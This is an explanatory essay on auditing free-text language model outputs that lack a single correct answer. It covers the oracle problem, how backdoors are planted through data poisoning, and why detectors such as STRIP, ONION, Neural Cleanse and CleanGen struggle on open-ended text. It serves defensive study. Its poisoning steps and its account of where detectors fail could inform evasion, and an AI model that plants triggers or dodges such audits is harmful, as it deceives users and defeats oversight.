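# Auditing open-ended model outputs when there is no single correct answer

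## What it means to check an answer when there is no answer key

Auditing a language model means deciding whether its output is acceptable, and often also whether somebody has tampered with the model. The easiest way is to compare the output with an answer already known to be right, and many defences against tampering work this way. This comparison is impossible for much of what people ask language models to write, because there is no single correct answer.

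*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) studied thousands of real user requests to OpenAI's GPT-4, some with a single right answer and many without. One user asks how many atoms there are in 6.71 grams of sulfur. Dividing by sulfur's molar mass and multiplying by Avogadro's number gives about 1.26 × 10²³, and a reply with a different number is wrong. Another user, whose girlfriend is buying a house, plans to marry her in a year or so and asks whether it is fair to help pay for it. A sensible adviser might suggest splitting the cost, signing an agreement first, or waiting until after the wedding, so no one could write down the correct reply in advance and mark the model against it.

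The atom count has a reference answer, meaning an answer that someone can establish as correct in advance and compare outputs with. The house question is an open-ended task, which is a task with several acceptable answers that differ in meaning. Classification is at the opposite extreme from open-ended tasks, where the model only picks a label from a short, fixed list of possible outputs, such as "spam" or "not spam".

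Open-ended requests are common. Jiang and colleagues had a language model classify 37,426 short English queries, and it labeled 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as having one answer. The model probably misclassified some borderline queries, but with a ratio of about three to one, open-ended queries would still outnumber the others even if it made many errors. A query's length has little to do with whether it is open-ended. "Name one meaning of life" is short and open-ended, while a request for an email that thanks Kathy for her fast reply, confirms her invoice and promises an update counts as closed because the content is fixed, even though the wording can vary.

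### The oracle problem

Software testers ran into the same difficulty decades before language models. They call any procedure that decides whether an output is acceptable an oracle, and they call the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described programs that people had "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". For example, engineers use a program to calculate the stresses in a new bridge because they do not already know them, so they have nothing to check the program against.

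*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts 694 publications on the subject by where the oracle comes from. The largest group, with 317 publications, deals with specified oracles, which rely on a written description of correct behaviour. For example, a description of a stack (a pile of items that a program adds to and removes from at the top) might state that adding an item to a stack that isn't full and then removing it leaves the stack unchanged. A tester can run those two steps and check whether the stack has changed.

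Another 245 publications concern derived oracles. Without a full description of correct behavior, the tester works from an earlier version of the program, a second program that another team wrote independently, or a relation that must hold between two runs. For example, *e*ᵃ times *e*⁻ᵃ must equal 1, so a tester can catch a faulty exponential function without knowing any correct outputs. Such relations also exist outside arithmetic. Nobody knows the right list of results for a web search, but a search for "X or Y" should not return fewer pages than a search for X alone.

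Implicit oracles, the subject of 76 publications, rely on general knowledge that certain events, such as a crash or a memory leak, are faults in nearly any program. The remaining 56 publications cover what to do when no automatic oracle is available and a person has to judge the output. The goal of this research is to give that human oracle fewer, shorter and more readable cases.

Derived oracles can accept behaviour that was wrong from the start, which matters a great deal for tampered models. A test that records what a program does today will pass tomorrow if the program has not changed, and *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) treats capturing intended rather than observed behaviour as an unsolved problem. Similarly, an auditor who compares a model with its own past outputs will accept any behaviour that an attacker planted before the record began.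 Comparing independent programs helps, but they can share a defect, so *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) treats unanimity among a panel of accepted programs as a measure of agreement rather than truth.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how a missing oracle can let an error pass for a finding. In the study, judge models (language models that rate or compare other models' outputs) had to pick the true answer from a pair containing one true and one false answer. A language model wrote the false answers in Turkish, but a setting meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts cut many of these answers off after five tokens (words or pieces of words). One judge then picked the true answer only 64% of the time in Turkish, against 96% in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500,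 and an experiment that swapped the model writing the false answers seemed to confirm it. But the truncation caused the entire gap, which vanished once Ballı corrected the setting. Reading the raw text by hand exposed the fault, which four statistical checks had missed.

For contrast, Ballı made another set of false answers by replacing the first number in each of 50 sentences, deliberately letting the replacement fail in 20. A plain string comparison with the originals caught all 20 failures. It was almost certain to, because a failed replacement leaves the two strings identical, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well the check would catch subtler faults. Even this crude check was impossible for the truncated Turkish answers, because they had no originals to compare against.

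### Three ways to lack an answer key

Let *A*(*x*) be the set of acceptable outputs for an input *x*. Comparing an output with a reference answer works when *A*(*x*) has only one member, apart from differences in wording, and the auditor knows what it is. That condition can fail in three different ways, and a method that handles one may be useless for another.

The answer may be hidden, meaning that *A*(*x*) has a single member but computing it takes a lot of work. Weyuker's programs are of this kind, and so is a question about what a thousand pages of contracts oblige a company to pay. An auditor can test a quicker checking method by computing the answers for a small sample and measuring how often the method agrees with them.

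In open-ended tasks, one input can have many valid outputs with different meanings, which is known as the one-to-many problem. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) contrasts dialogue, which has this problem, with translation, where the source sentence fixes the meaning of the output. In the paper's film-subtitle data, the reply to "you don't have to eat it" is "just smell it", but "good, because I won't" would have worked just as well. If a model gives two answers that differ in meaning, both may therefore be fine, whereas at least one would be wrong if the input had only one correct answer.

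Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, and complete if it accepts everything acceptable. By these definitions, marking open-ended replies against one good reference answer is sound but far from complete, because it rejects every acceptable reply except one. Having many acceptable answers does not by itself make checking hard, though. Another request in Jiang and colleagues' collection, for a sentence whose last word is "apple", has endless acceptable answers, yet a one-line program can check the ending. Checking becomes hard when deciding whether a reply belongs in *A*(*x*) takes judgement.

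Competent people may also disagree about what belongs in *A*(*x*), so each in effect has a different set. Soundness and completeness both refer to a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict, and it is unclear that one exists in a disputed case. Putting more resources into the check does not help much. The auditor has to decide whose standard to apply, or how to use several at once.

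Real requests mix questions that have one correct answer, questions that have several good answers, and questions on which people disagree. For example, an unmarried couple might ask how to divide the cost of a house. There is a correct answer about what share the law gives an unmarried partner, though it may take a lawyer to find it. There are several fair ways to divide the cost. People will still disagree about whether a partner who doesn't yet own any of the house should pay at all.

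### Backdoors and poisoning

Most bad answers come from ordinary weakness in the model. Some come from an attacker, and the attacks that concern auditors most are designed to pass routine checks. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare string such as "cf", one of several that Sun and colleagues inserted at random positions, or something less visible, such as a particular sentence structure. The target output is what the attacker wants the model to produce in response to the trigger.

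The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The attacker picks a trigger, inserts it into some of the training examples, and replaces the correct outputs of those examples with the target output. Training on the mixture of clean and poisoned examples then teaches the model to behave normally on normal inputs and to give the target output when the trigger is present. Vassilev, in a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, said that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can be enough to induce failures.

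A backdoored model does well on an ordinary test set because the test set does not contain the trigger. Defenders can respond in two broad ways while the model is in use. One is input sanitising, which removes or rewrites suspicious parts of an input before the model answers it. The other is an anomaly detector, which flags inputs, outputs or internal states unlike those seen in normal operation. The detector often has to learn what is normal from a trusted set, a small collection of examples on which the model is known to behave normally.

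An attacker who poisons a classifier's training data wants it to output a particular label, and a defender can watch for that label. When a model generates free text, the attacker can aim for many different outputs. Sun and colleagues used the same malicious output in every poisoned example in their translation experiments. In their dialogue experiments, however, the target was any reply containing hateful language, and the poisoned training data held 134,436 different ones. A defender looking for one repeated suspicious sentence would not find it. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless found that research on defences focused on text classification and largely overlooked models that generate text.

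### Measuring a detector

Any oracle that is not perfect makes errors of two kinds. It can miss a bad output or raise a false alarm over a harmless one, and *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* recommends thinking of oracles as useful aids that sometimes point to the wrong decision. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are bad:

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass | Total |
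|---|---|---|---|
| Bad output | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless output | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The detection rate is the share of bad cases that the detector flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. (Cheng and colleagues call this the "false rejection rate".) Because harmless cases far outnumber bad ones, 49 of the 65 flags, about three in four, are false even at a 5% false-alarm rate.

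Most detectors give each output a score, and the auditor chooses the threshold at which an output is flagged. A lower threshold catches more bad outputs but raises more false alarms. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate bad outputs from good ones without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad output scores higher than a random good one. Suppose two bad outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The bad output scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be poor in practice, because AUROC averages over thresholds that would produce more false alarms than any reviewer could check.

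Filling in such a table requires knowing which outputs are bad. Researchers who study backdoors usually know, because they planted the backdoors themselves, although a detector that finds those may miss backdoors planted by someone else. Without such knowledge, the evaluation needs its own oracle. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) presents an automatic tester for language models that look up documents before answering. Its evaluation sampled 382 of the 41,926 flagged failures and had four larger language models vote on whether each was a real failure. If the votes are trustworthy, they can be used to estimate how many flags were right, but not the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, because the sample included no cases that the tester had passed.

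### What can stand in for the missing answer

In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) suggest asking what one would cite to defend any oracle's verdict. They reviewed 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles for ordinary software, and in just over half, the oracles reach a verdict without any specification. Suppose a test expects a calendar program to report that 1900 was not a leap year. That expectation may rest on the written rule about centuries or only on what a language model learned in training. The test looks the same either way, but a tester whose verdict is challenged has little to cite without the rule. Using a judge model does not show what the verdict rests on either, because the judge might be applying a specification, its own knowledge, or a rubric, which is a written list of separately scored criteria.

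For open-ended text there are eight main candidates, and each has its own way of going wrong.

| Stand-in | What the auditor asks | A likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted model | Would a model believed to be clean treat this output as normal? | The trusted model is weaker, or has the same fault |
| The model's internals | Does the processing behind this output look unusual? | Unusual processing can be harmless |
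| The model's other answers | Does the model say something compatible when asked again? | The model repeats the same error every time |
| Checkable parts | Do the separate claims or steps hold up? | Sound parts add up to a bad whole |
| A judge model | Does another model rate the output as acceptable? | The judge has biases of its own |
| Other models' answers | Does this answer help to predict what other models say? | The models share a mistake |
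| A population of outputs | Does a large batch differ from a normal batch? | One rare bad output disappears in the crowd |
| A range of human opinion | Does the answer fall within what competent people accept? | The sample of people leaves out a reasonable view |

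## Defences that need a correct label, and why free text breaks them

The best-known early defences against backdoors and manipulated inputs date from about 2017 to 2021, and nearly all of them protect classifiers. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, so a photo might come out as 90% cat, 8% dog and 2% fox. The defender can check whether the probabilities or the top label changed, or which label an attacker might be aiming at. It is much less clear what any of these checks would mean for a paragraph of text.

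The methods are old, but later defences reuse their ideas. They rely on the label at different steps, so losing it weakens some of them more than others.

### Comparing two predictions

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes a way to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, even if it has no backdoor. These attacks exploit fine detail that the classifier does not need, so the method removes some of it. One "squeezer" reduces the number of colours a pixel can have, and others smooth out differences between pixels. If only black and white are allowed, a pixel with brightness 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 rounds to 0, and it still does after an attacker raises it to 0.4.

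The defender runs the classifier on the original image and on the squeezed copy, then adds up how far the probability of each label moved. This sum is the L1 distance:

score = Σᵢ | gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x_squeezed) |

Here gᵢ(x) is the probability of label i. If squeezing changes the photo above from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.10, 0.85, 0.05), the score is 0.80 + 0.77 + 0.03 = 1.60, close to the maximum of 2. The check flags any image whose score exceeds a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set so that no more than 5% of harmless images exceeded it. The best combinations of squeezers caught 98% of successful adversarial examples among handwritten digits and about 85% in two collections of colour photographs. The attacks in these tests were not designed to evade the defence, so the figures are probably optimistic.

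The threshold was 0.003 for the digits and 1.21 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. ImageNet needed a higher threshold because squeezing often changed the prediction for harmless photographs too. The more an output varies for harmless reasons, the larger a change has to be before it suggests an attack.

The opposite symptom, a prediction that stays the same when the input changes, can also reveal a backdoor. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *STRIP* with a digit classifier whose backdoor made it answer 7 whenever a small square appeared in the corner of the image. They blended an image of an 8 with images of other digits. The predicted digit varied with the blended-in image unless the square was present, in which case it was always 7.

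STRIP makes N blended copies of each input and calculates the average entropy of the predictions:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability of label i for copy n. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one label and 1 when it is split evenly between two. The defence flags an input when the average entropy of its copies is low. The formula measures how unsure the classifier is about each copy, not how much the copies disagree. In these experiments this distinction made little difference, since an ordinary classifier is often unsure about two overlaid digits.

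With 100 copies per image and a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the digits that carried the square. It missed none of the triggered images in four other tests. However, Gao and colleagues assumed a trigger that works on any image and concede that STRIP appears ineffective against triggers that work only on certain classes.

They also suggested a version for text that replaces random words instead of blending images. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended the idea beyond images but still measured the entropy of predicted labels.

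STRIP needs many predictions for each input. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, got by with two. The defender first picks a label to protect, such as "not spam", and a rare word. The defender then adjusts the model's numerical representation of that word until adding it to a clean "not spam" message lowers the probability of "not spam" by a chosen amount, such as 0.1. When a new message arrives and the model labels it "not spam", the defender adds the word and runs the model again:

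drop = p("not spam" | message) − p("not spam" | message + word)

If the message contains a trigger, the probability hardly moves, so the method flags messages whose probability drops too little. This depends on the trigger still producing the target label when the words around it change. When Yang and colleagues put a trigger into a string of random words, two backdoored models still gave the target label more than 99% of the time.

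All three methods need to measure how far an output has moved. A language model produces probabilities for the next token, not for the answer as a whole. Suppose it starts its reply to a request with "Sure" and its reply to a simplified copy with "Yes". The L1 distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities could be close to 2, even if the replies go on to say the same thing. After the first word that differs, the replies no longer line up, so comparing them position by position stops making sense. There are ways to compare whole texts, but no agreed distance that works for paragraphs as L1 does for labels.

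Randomness makes this worse. A classifier normally gives the same probabilities each time it is run on the same image, but language models often choose tokens partly at random and can answer the same question differently on each run. A feature-squeezing check treats changes in output as signs of tampering, so it would flag this sampling noise. STRIP flags outputs that vary too little, so it could miss a backdoor if sampling noise made the model produce a different hateful reply each time. It would also flag a harmless chatbot that declines every medical question with the same sentence.

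RAP also requires the defender to choose what to protect. "Not spam" is an obvious choice for an email filter, but a chatbot has no single reply whose probability the defender could track.

### Deleting suspicious words

A rare trigger word such as "cf" makes a sentence read badly, and a language model can detect this without any information about backdoors. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this to sanitise inputs. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, which is high for awkward or surprising text.

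ONION first calculates the perplexity p₀ of the whole sentence, using the language model GPT-2. It then leaves out each word in turn and calculates the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of word i is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

Removing "cf" from "I really love cf this 3D movie" makes the sentence much more natural, so "cf" gets a high score. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the classifier.

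In a test on film reviews with inserted trigger words, ONION reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 38%. It removed the trigger from 690 of 912 poisoned reviews, and the attack then worked on 18% of those. The attack worked on all 222 reviews where the trigger remained. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the success rate on the same model fell by only 24 percentage points.

The suspicion score does not depend on the classifier's output, but tuning and evaluating the defence both require labels. Qi and colleagues tuned the threshold by checking that the classifier stayed accurate on normal reviews, and they measured success by whether it stopped giving the attacker's label. Neither step works on free text without another way to tell a good output from a bad one.

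Labels also make ONION's mistakes look harmless. On average it deleted 0.63 words from each clean review, yet the classifier's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In one poisoned review it removed the innocent word "screen" along with the trigger "mn", without harming the classification. The classifier only had to choose between two labels, and few reviews depend on a single word for theirs. But if somebody asks a chatbot to write to their landlord about a broken boiler, deleting "boiler" from the request ruins the letter. Most of the words ONION wrongly deleted were rare, and in a real request the rare word is often the name, drug or machine the person is asking about.

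Even with classifiers, these defences let a good share of attacks through. Cheng and colleagues compared several of them against the trigger "cf" in a setting where the attack always succeeded without a defence. The attack still succeeded 64% of the time with ONION, 29% with an entropy-based method of the STRIP type and 27% with RAP. With free text, the defences also lose some of what they rely on.

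### Sorting the training data by label

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples directly. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) observed that a classifier gives a poisoned example its label for a different reason than it gives clean examples the same label. In one of their datasets, most of the images labelled "speed limit" showed speed limit signs, but some showed stop signs with a sticky note. A classifier trained on these data labels both kinds of image "speed limit", but its activations (the numbers its internal units produce) differ between them.

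Their method, activation clustering, trains a classifier on the untrusted data and records the activations of the last hidden layer for every training example. It sorts these by the label the classifier assigns, compresses them to fewer dimensions, and splits each label's group into two clusters. Because the clustering step always produces two clusters, even when nothing is wrong, the defender needs a way to tell whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues proposed several:

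- **Size.** Clean groups tended to split into roughly equal halves, while poisoned examples formed a smaller cluster of their own.
- **Fit.** A standard measure of how well two clusters describe the data, the silhouette score, was low for clean groups and high for poisoned ones.
- **Retraining.** The defender trains a new classifier without the suspect cluster and asks it to label that cluster. If it mostly calls the "speed limit" images stop signs, they were probably poisoned.

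The method does not require a trusted set, which is a great advantage, but it needs the labels both to form the groups and to interpret the retraining test.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also worked through the training data one label at a time. For each label, they took the classifier's internal representation R(xᵢ) of every example, subtracted the average R̄, and found the direction v in which the examples varied most. The outlier score of an example measures how far it lies from the average in that direction:

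τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the classifier. Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. As few as 250 poisoned images could make a classifier misread more than 90% of test images that carried the trigger. After removal and retraining, the misclassification rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a classifier trained on clean data.

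They also proved that the method can separate poisoned from clean examples if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of a label's examples and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 250 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, ε is about 0.05, so the averages must be at least about 11σ apart to meet this condition.

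Now suppose the same images had no labels and the defender had to search all 50,000 at once. The poisoned share would drop to about 0.005, and the required distance would rise to about 35σ. The value of σ would also grow, because the set would mix birds, trucks and ships. The direction of greatest variation might then simply run from birds to trucks. The exact figures matter little, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and Tran and colleagues call its constants somewhat arbitrary. But they show how much the defence depends on labels, because sorting by label gathers the poisoned images into one small group where the other images look alike.

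Chatbot training data consist of requests and replies that are not divided into classes. A defender could sort them by topic, but the choice of topics would partly determine which clusters stand out, and a small, distinct cluster might contain only harmless text, such as recipes. The retraining test would not help either, because a new model would almost never reproduce the exact reply in the training data, so every cluster would look poisoned. Even so, sorting by class persists, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still computes spectral signatures separately for each class.

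An attacker who always uses the same malicious sentence gives the defender something like a label, because the defender can group the training examples with identical outputs. Sun and colleagues used a fixed target of this kind in their translation experiments but not in their dialogue experiments.

### Trying every possible target

If an image classifier has only ten labels, an attacker can choose from only ten wrong answers. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, checks each label of a trained classifier without seeing its training data. It searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to almost any image. Getting the classifier to label almost every image "cat" normally takes a large patch, but a small one is enough if "cat" is the target of a backdoor, because the backdoor provides a shortcut to that label.

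The search minimises

classification error for the chosen label + λ · (size of the patch)

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. After repeating it for every label, the defender looks for a patch that is unusually small compared with the others. Suppose five labels need patches of size 95, 100, 105, 110 and 20. The median is 100, and the typical distance from it (the median of the five distances) is 5. Wang and colleagues divide each patch's distance from the median by 1.4826 times this typical distance, and flag small patches that score above 2. The patch of size 20 scores 80/7.4, or about 11.

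All six backdoored models in their tests scored above 3, and all the clean ones scored below 2. The method was less precise at identifying the target label. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, one per person, it flagged the true target and 23 labels that were not targets.

It was also slow, taking an average of 14.6 seconds per label in that model, or 5.2 hours for the full list. A shortcut that dropped unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours. For the larger face-recognition models, with 2,622 labels, a full search could take up to 17 days.

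Free text has too many possible outputs to check one by one. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token replies. Checking only the 134,436 hateful replies from the dialogue experiments, at 14.6 seconds each, would take about 23 days, and the defender would not have that list. The attacker in those experiments accepted any hateful reply, so there was no single target for the defender to find.

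The comparison between labels would also fail. Neural Cleanse assumes that most labels have no backdoor and that the patches needed to produce them are broadly similar in size. But some sentences are far easier to get out of a chatbot than others. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" is so easy to produce that it would look like a backdoor.

### Translation against dialogue

Sun and colleagues directly tested what happens when a defence compares free-text outputs. They planted backdoors in models that translated English into German, using the standard IWSLT and WMT collections, and in a dialogue model that replied to lines from film subtitles. Only the dialogue task has the one-to-many problem.

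Their first defence deletes one word of the input at a time and watches the output. If x is the input, f(x) the model's output and x∖xᵢ the input without word i, the score is

Score(x) = maxᵢ Dis( f(x), f(x∖xᵢ) )

Dis is the difference in meaning between two outputs. Sun and colleagues measured it with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts using numerical representations of their meanings in context. They reasoned that deleting an ordinary word would change the output's meaning only slightly, whereas deleting a trigger would switch off the backdoor and change the meaning completely. A second version of the defence rewords the entire input instead of deleting words, because some triggers are sentence structures rather than particular words.

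Both versions assume that a small change to the input leaves the meaning of a good output roughly the same. Sun and colleagues found a counterexample in their own dialogue model, which answered "David" to "what 's your name?" and "John" to "what is your name?". Either name is a good reply from a film character, but the meaning changed, so the defence would flag the question as poisoned.

### Working backwards from the reply

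To fix this, Sun and colleagues trained a second model on clean data with the inputs and outputs swapped, so that it estimates how likely a given line is to have come before a given reply. "David" and "John" are different answers, but a question asking for a name is likely to have come before either of them and unlikely to have come before a burst of abuse.

Let x be the original input and y the output it produces, and let x′ be the altered input with output y′. The backward-probability score is

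Score(x) = (1/|x|) · | log p(x | y) − log p(x′ | y′) |

where |x| is the length of the input and p(x | y) is the second model's estimate of the probability of x given y. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "what 's your name?" counts as five tokens. Its log probability given "David" is −6.0, and the log probability of the reworded question given "John" is −6.5. The score is 0.5/5, or 0.1. If the original input had instead triggered abuse and had a log probability of −21.5, the score would be 15/5, or 3.

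The table gives the results for inserted trigger words, with the false-alarm rate first and the detection rate second.

| Check | Translation (IWSLT) | Translation (WMT) | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a word, compare outputs | 0.02 / 0.97 | 0.04 / 0.98 | 0.21 / 0.96 |
| Reword the input, compare outputs | 0.04 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.93 |
| ONION | 0.04 / 0.95 | 0.07 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.94 |
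| Backward probability | 0.01 / 0.98 | 0.02 / 0.98 | 0.02 / 0.97 |

The word-deletion check catches almost as many attacks on dialogue as on translation, but it flags about ten times as many harmless inputs on dialogue as on IWSLT. ONION, which looks only at the input, does no worse on dialogue than on translation. It should have done worse if film subtitles were simply harder to screen for strange words. The extra false alarms therefore seem to come from comparing outputs, as Sun and colleagues argue.

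Apart from the problem of several valid answers, deleting words is a poor way to look for a trigger that no single word carries, whatever the task. When the trigger was a choice of synonyms, the word-deletion check flagged 32% of harmless inputs on IWSLT and caught only 68% of attacks. ONION did worse, flagging 42% and catching 53%. Backward probability did far better, flagging 4% and catching 94%. It was weaker against attacks that add no trigger and work through ordinary-looking training examples, where it flagged 12% to 17% of harmless inputs across the three datasets and caught 86% to 90% of attacks.

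These figures probably overstate how well all the defences work. ONION's score for a harmless sentence depends only on the sentence, so its false-alarm rate should be the same whatever attack the defender expects. Yet on IWSLT the rate was 0.04 in the test with inserted words and 0.42 in the test with synonyms. The most likely explanation is that Sun and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each attack, which a defender could not do without knowing the attack.

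The lack of a single correct answer also made it hard to measure the attacks themselves. Sun and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference answer. An untampered IWSLT translation model scored 28.78 and an untampered dialogue model 1.86. The low score is weak evidence of the dialogue model's quality, since a good reply will rarely use the same words as the film script. After the attack, the translation models scored close to 100 against the attacker's fixed sentence, so the attack had clearly worked. The dialogue model scored only 4.13 against the hateful replies, which makes it hard to tell how often it was abusive.

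Backward probability requires a second model and clean data to train it on, and a defender with enough clean data might prefer to train a new model and discard the suspect one. Some later defences have similar requirements. For example, Cheng and colleagues describe one in which a clean model replaces suspicious tokens as the suspect model generates text.

The method also assumes that all good replies predict the input about equally well. "David" suggests a question about names. "Why do you want to know?" is also a fair answer to that question, but it could follow almost anything, so its backward probability is low. Switching between the two replies could therefore raise a false alarm. The test replies averaged about six words, which left limited room for this problem. It is unclear how well the method would work on a page of advice, and many sensible pages of advice would not let a reader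 guess the exact request.

### How many alarms are real

A false-alarm rate of 0.21 may sound tolerable for a detector that catches 96% of attacks. Whether it is depends on how rare attacks are. Let π be the share of inputs that somebody has tampered with, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose that one input in 1,000 is tampered with. A million inputs then include 1,000 bad ones and 999,000 harmless ones, and the rates above give these results:

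| Check | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a word, IWSLT translation | 970 | 19,980 | about 1 in 22 |
| Delete a word, dialogue | 960 | 209,790 | about 1 in 220 |
| ONION, dialogue | 940 | 29,970 | about 1 in 33 |
| Backward probability, dialogue | 970 | 19,980 | about 1 in 22 |

A service that handled 10,000 dialogue inputs a day would get about 2,100 alarms from the word-deletion check, of which around ten would be real attacks. No reviewer would read that many carefully for long. Backward probability would raise about 210 alarms for the same ten attacks, and a small team could manage that many.

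Even so, 21 alarms in 22 would be false. Half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.001, a twentieth of the best dialogue figure. Bad inputs may also be rarer than the assumed one in 1,000. If only one in 100,000 were bad, about one backward-probability alarm in 2,000 would be real. Xu and colleagues, writing about classifiers, noted that most inputs are harmless in practice, so a detector can be accurate overall and still be useless for security if it raises too many false alarms.

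The word-deletion check is somewhat more useful for finding out whether the model has a backdoor than for judging whether one particular input is bad, because it also shows which word caused each alarm. A real trigger should come up repeatedly, while many of the false alarms should be scattered over different words. But "name" might also come up often without being a trigger, because the model keeps giving different answers about what it is called.

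### Would a better measure of meaning help?

BERTScore dates from 2019, and current language models are much better at judging whether two texts mean the same thing. A better measure might make the output comparison work.

A good measure of meaning would prevent some false alarms. When a model says the same thing in different words, such as "sure, I'd be glad to" and "yes, happy to help", the measure would give the two answers a distance near zero. On tasks like translation, where the input largely fixes the meaning of the output, most false alarms may well come from this kind of rewording.

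"David" and "John", however, are different names, and a perfect measure of meaning would register the difference. It would also separate two pieces of advice to the man whose girlfriend is buying a house, one to split the cost and the other to wait until after the wedding. A better measure might even raise more alarms here, because it would detect real differences that a cruder one missed.

Removing the randomness does not solve this either. If a defender makes a language model choose the most probable token every time, the same input normally gives the same reply, but these defences work by changing the input. When two good answers are almost equally likely, a small change to the input can switch the model from one to the other.

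The defender could raise the threshold until ordinary differences between good answers are no longer flagged, as Xu and colleagues in effect did for ImageNet. But the defence would then detect only attacks that change the meaning by more than good answers normally differ from each other. It might still catch an attack that replaces a polite reply with abuse, but it would miss one that replaces one sensible recommendation with another.

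The defender wants to know whether both answers are acceptable, which is the oracle problem again. It is sometimes easy to solve. Sun and colleagues used a dictionary of hate speech to pick out the malicious replies for their dialogue experiments, so a defender with the same dictionary could have caught those replies by searching for its words. Such a search turns free text back into two labels, "hateful" and "not hateful", and works when the defender knows what kind of output to look for. It would not catch a model that had learned to favour one company's products whenever several were equally good, because each recommendation would be acceptable on its own.

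## Detecting tampered models that write free text

Most newer detectors for free text are meant to work even when the defender does not know what kind of bad output to look for, so they use some other sign of tampering instead of a label. CleanGen and ConfGuard check a reply while the model writes it. BAIT, CodeScan and a scanner from Microsoft examine a model before anyone uses it. These detectors did well on most of the attacks their developers tried, but many of those attacks made the model write the same text, or code with the same structure, every time.

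### Checking each token against a second model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, observed that a backdoored model gives the attacker's words much higher probabilities than another model would. Their defence, CleanGen, therefore runs a second model, called the reference model, next to the suspect one. Whenever the suspect model picks a token xₜ, CleanGen divides that model's probability for the token by the reference model's:

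sₜ = P(xₜ | earlier tokens) / P_ref(xₜ | earlier tokens)

If the ratio is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model, and the suspect model continues from there.

One attack trained a model to bring up McDonald's. When a user asked what a polygon is, the model gave a normal definition and then mentioned the McDonald's logo as an everyday example. The table uses invented probabilities to show how CleanGen might handle the phrase "the logo of McDonald's", and it treats "McDonald" as one token.

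| Token | Suspect model | Reference model | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.7 | keep |
| logo | 0.36 | 0.03 | 12 | keep |
| of | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | keep |
| McDonald | 0.80 | 0.004 | 200 | replace |

The reference model might write "a" instead, and the sentence could end with the logo of a bank.

Li and colleagues tested CleanGen against five attacks on models with about seven billion parameters. The last two columns give the share of replies in which the attack succeeded.

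| Attack | What counts as success | Without CleanGen | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand promotion | The reply mentions "McDonald" | 20% | 0% |
| Code injection | The code contains a planted print command | 45% | 0% |
| Sentiment steering | The reply about Joe Biden is negative | 35% | 2% |
| Harmful request after a banking question, same message | The model helps | 77% | 3% |
| Harmful request after a banking question, next message | The model helps | 65% | 2% |

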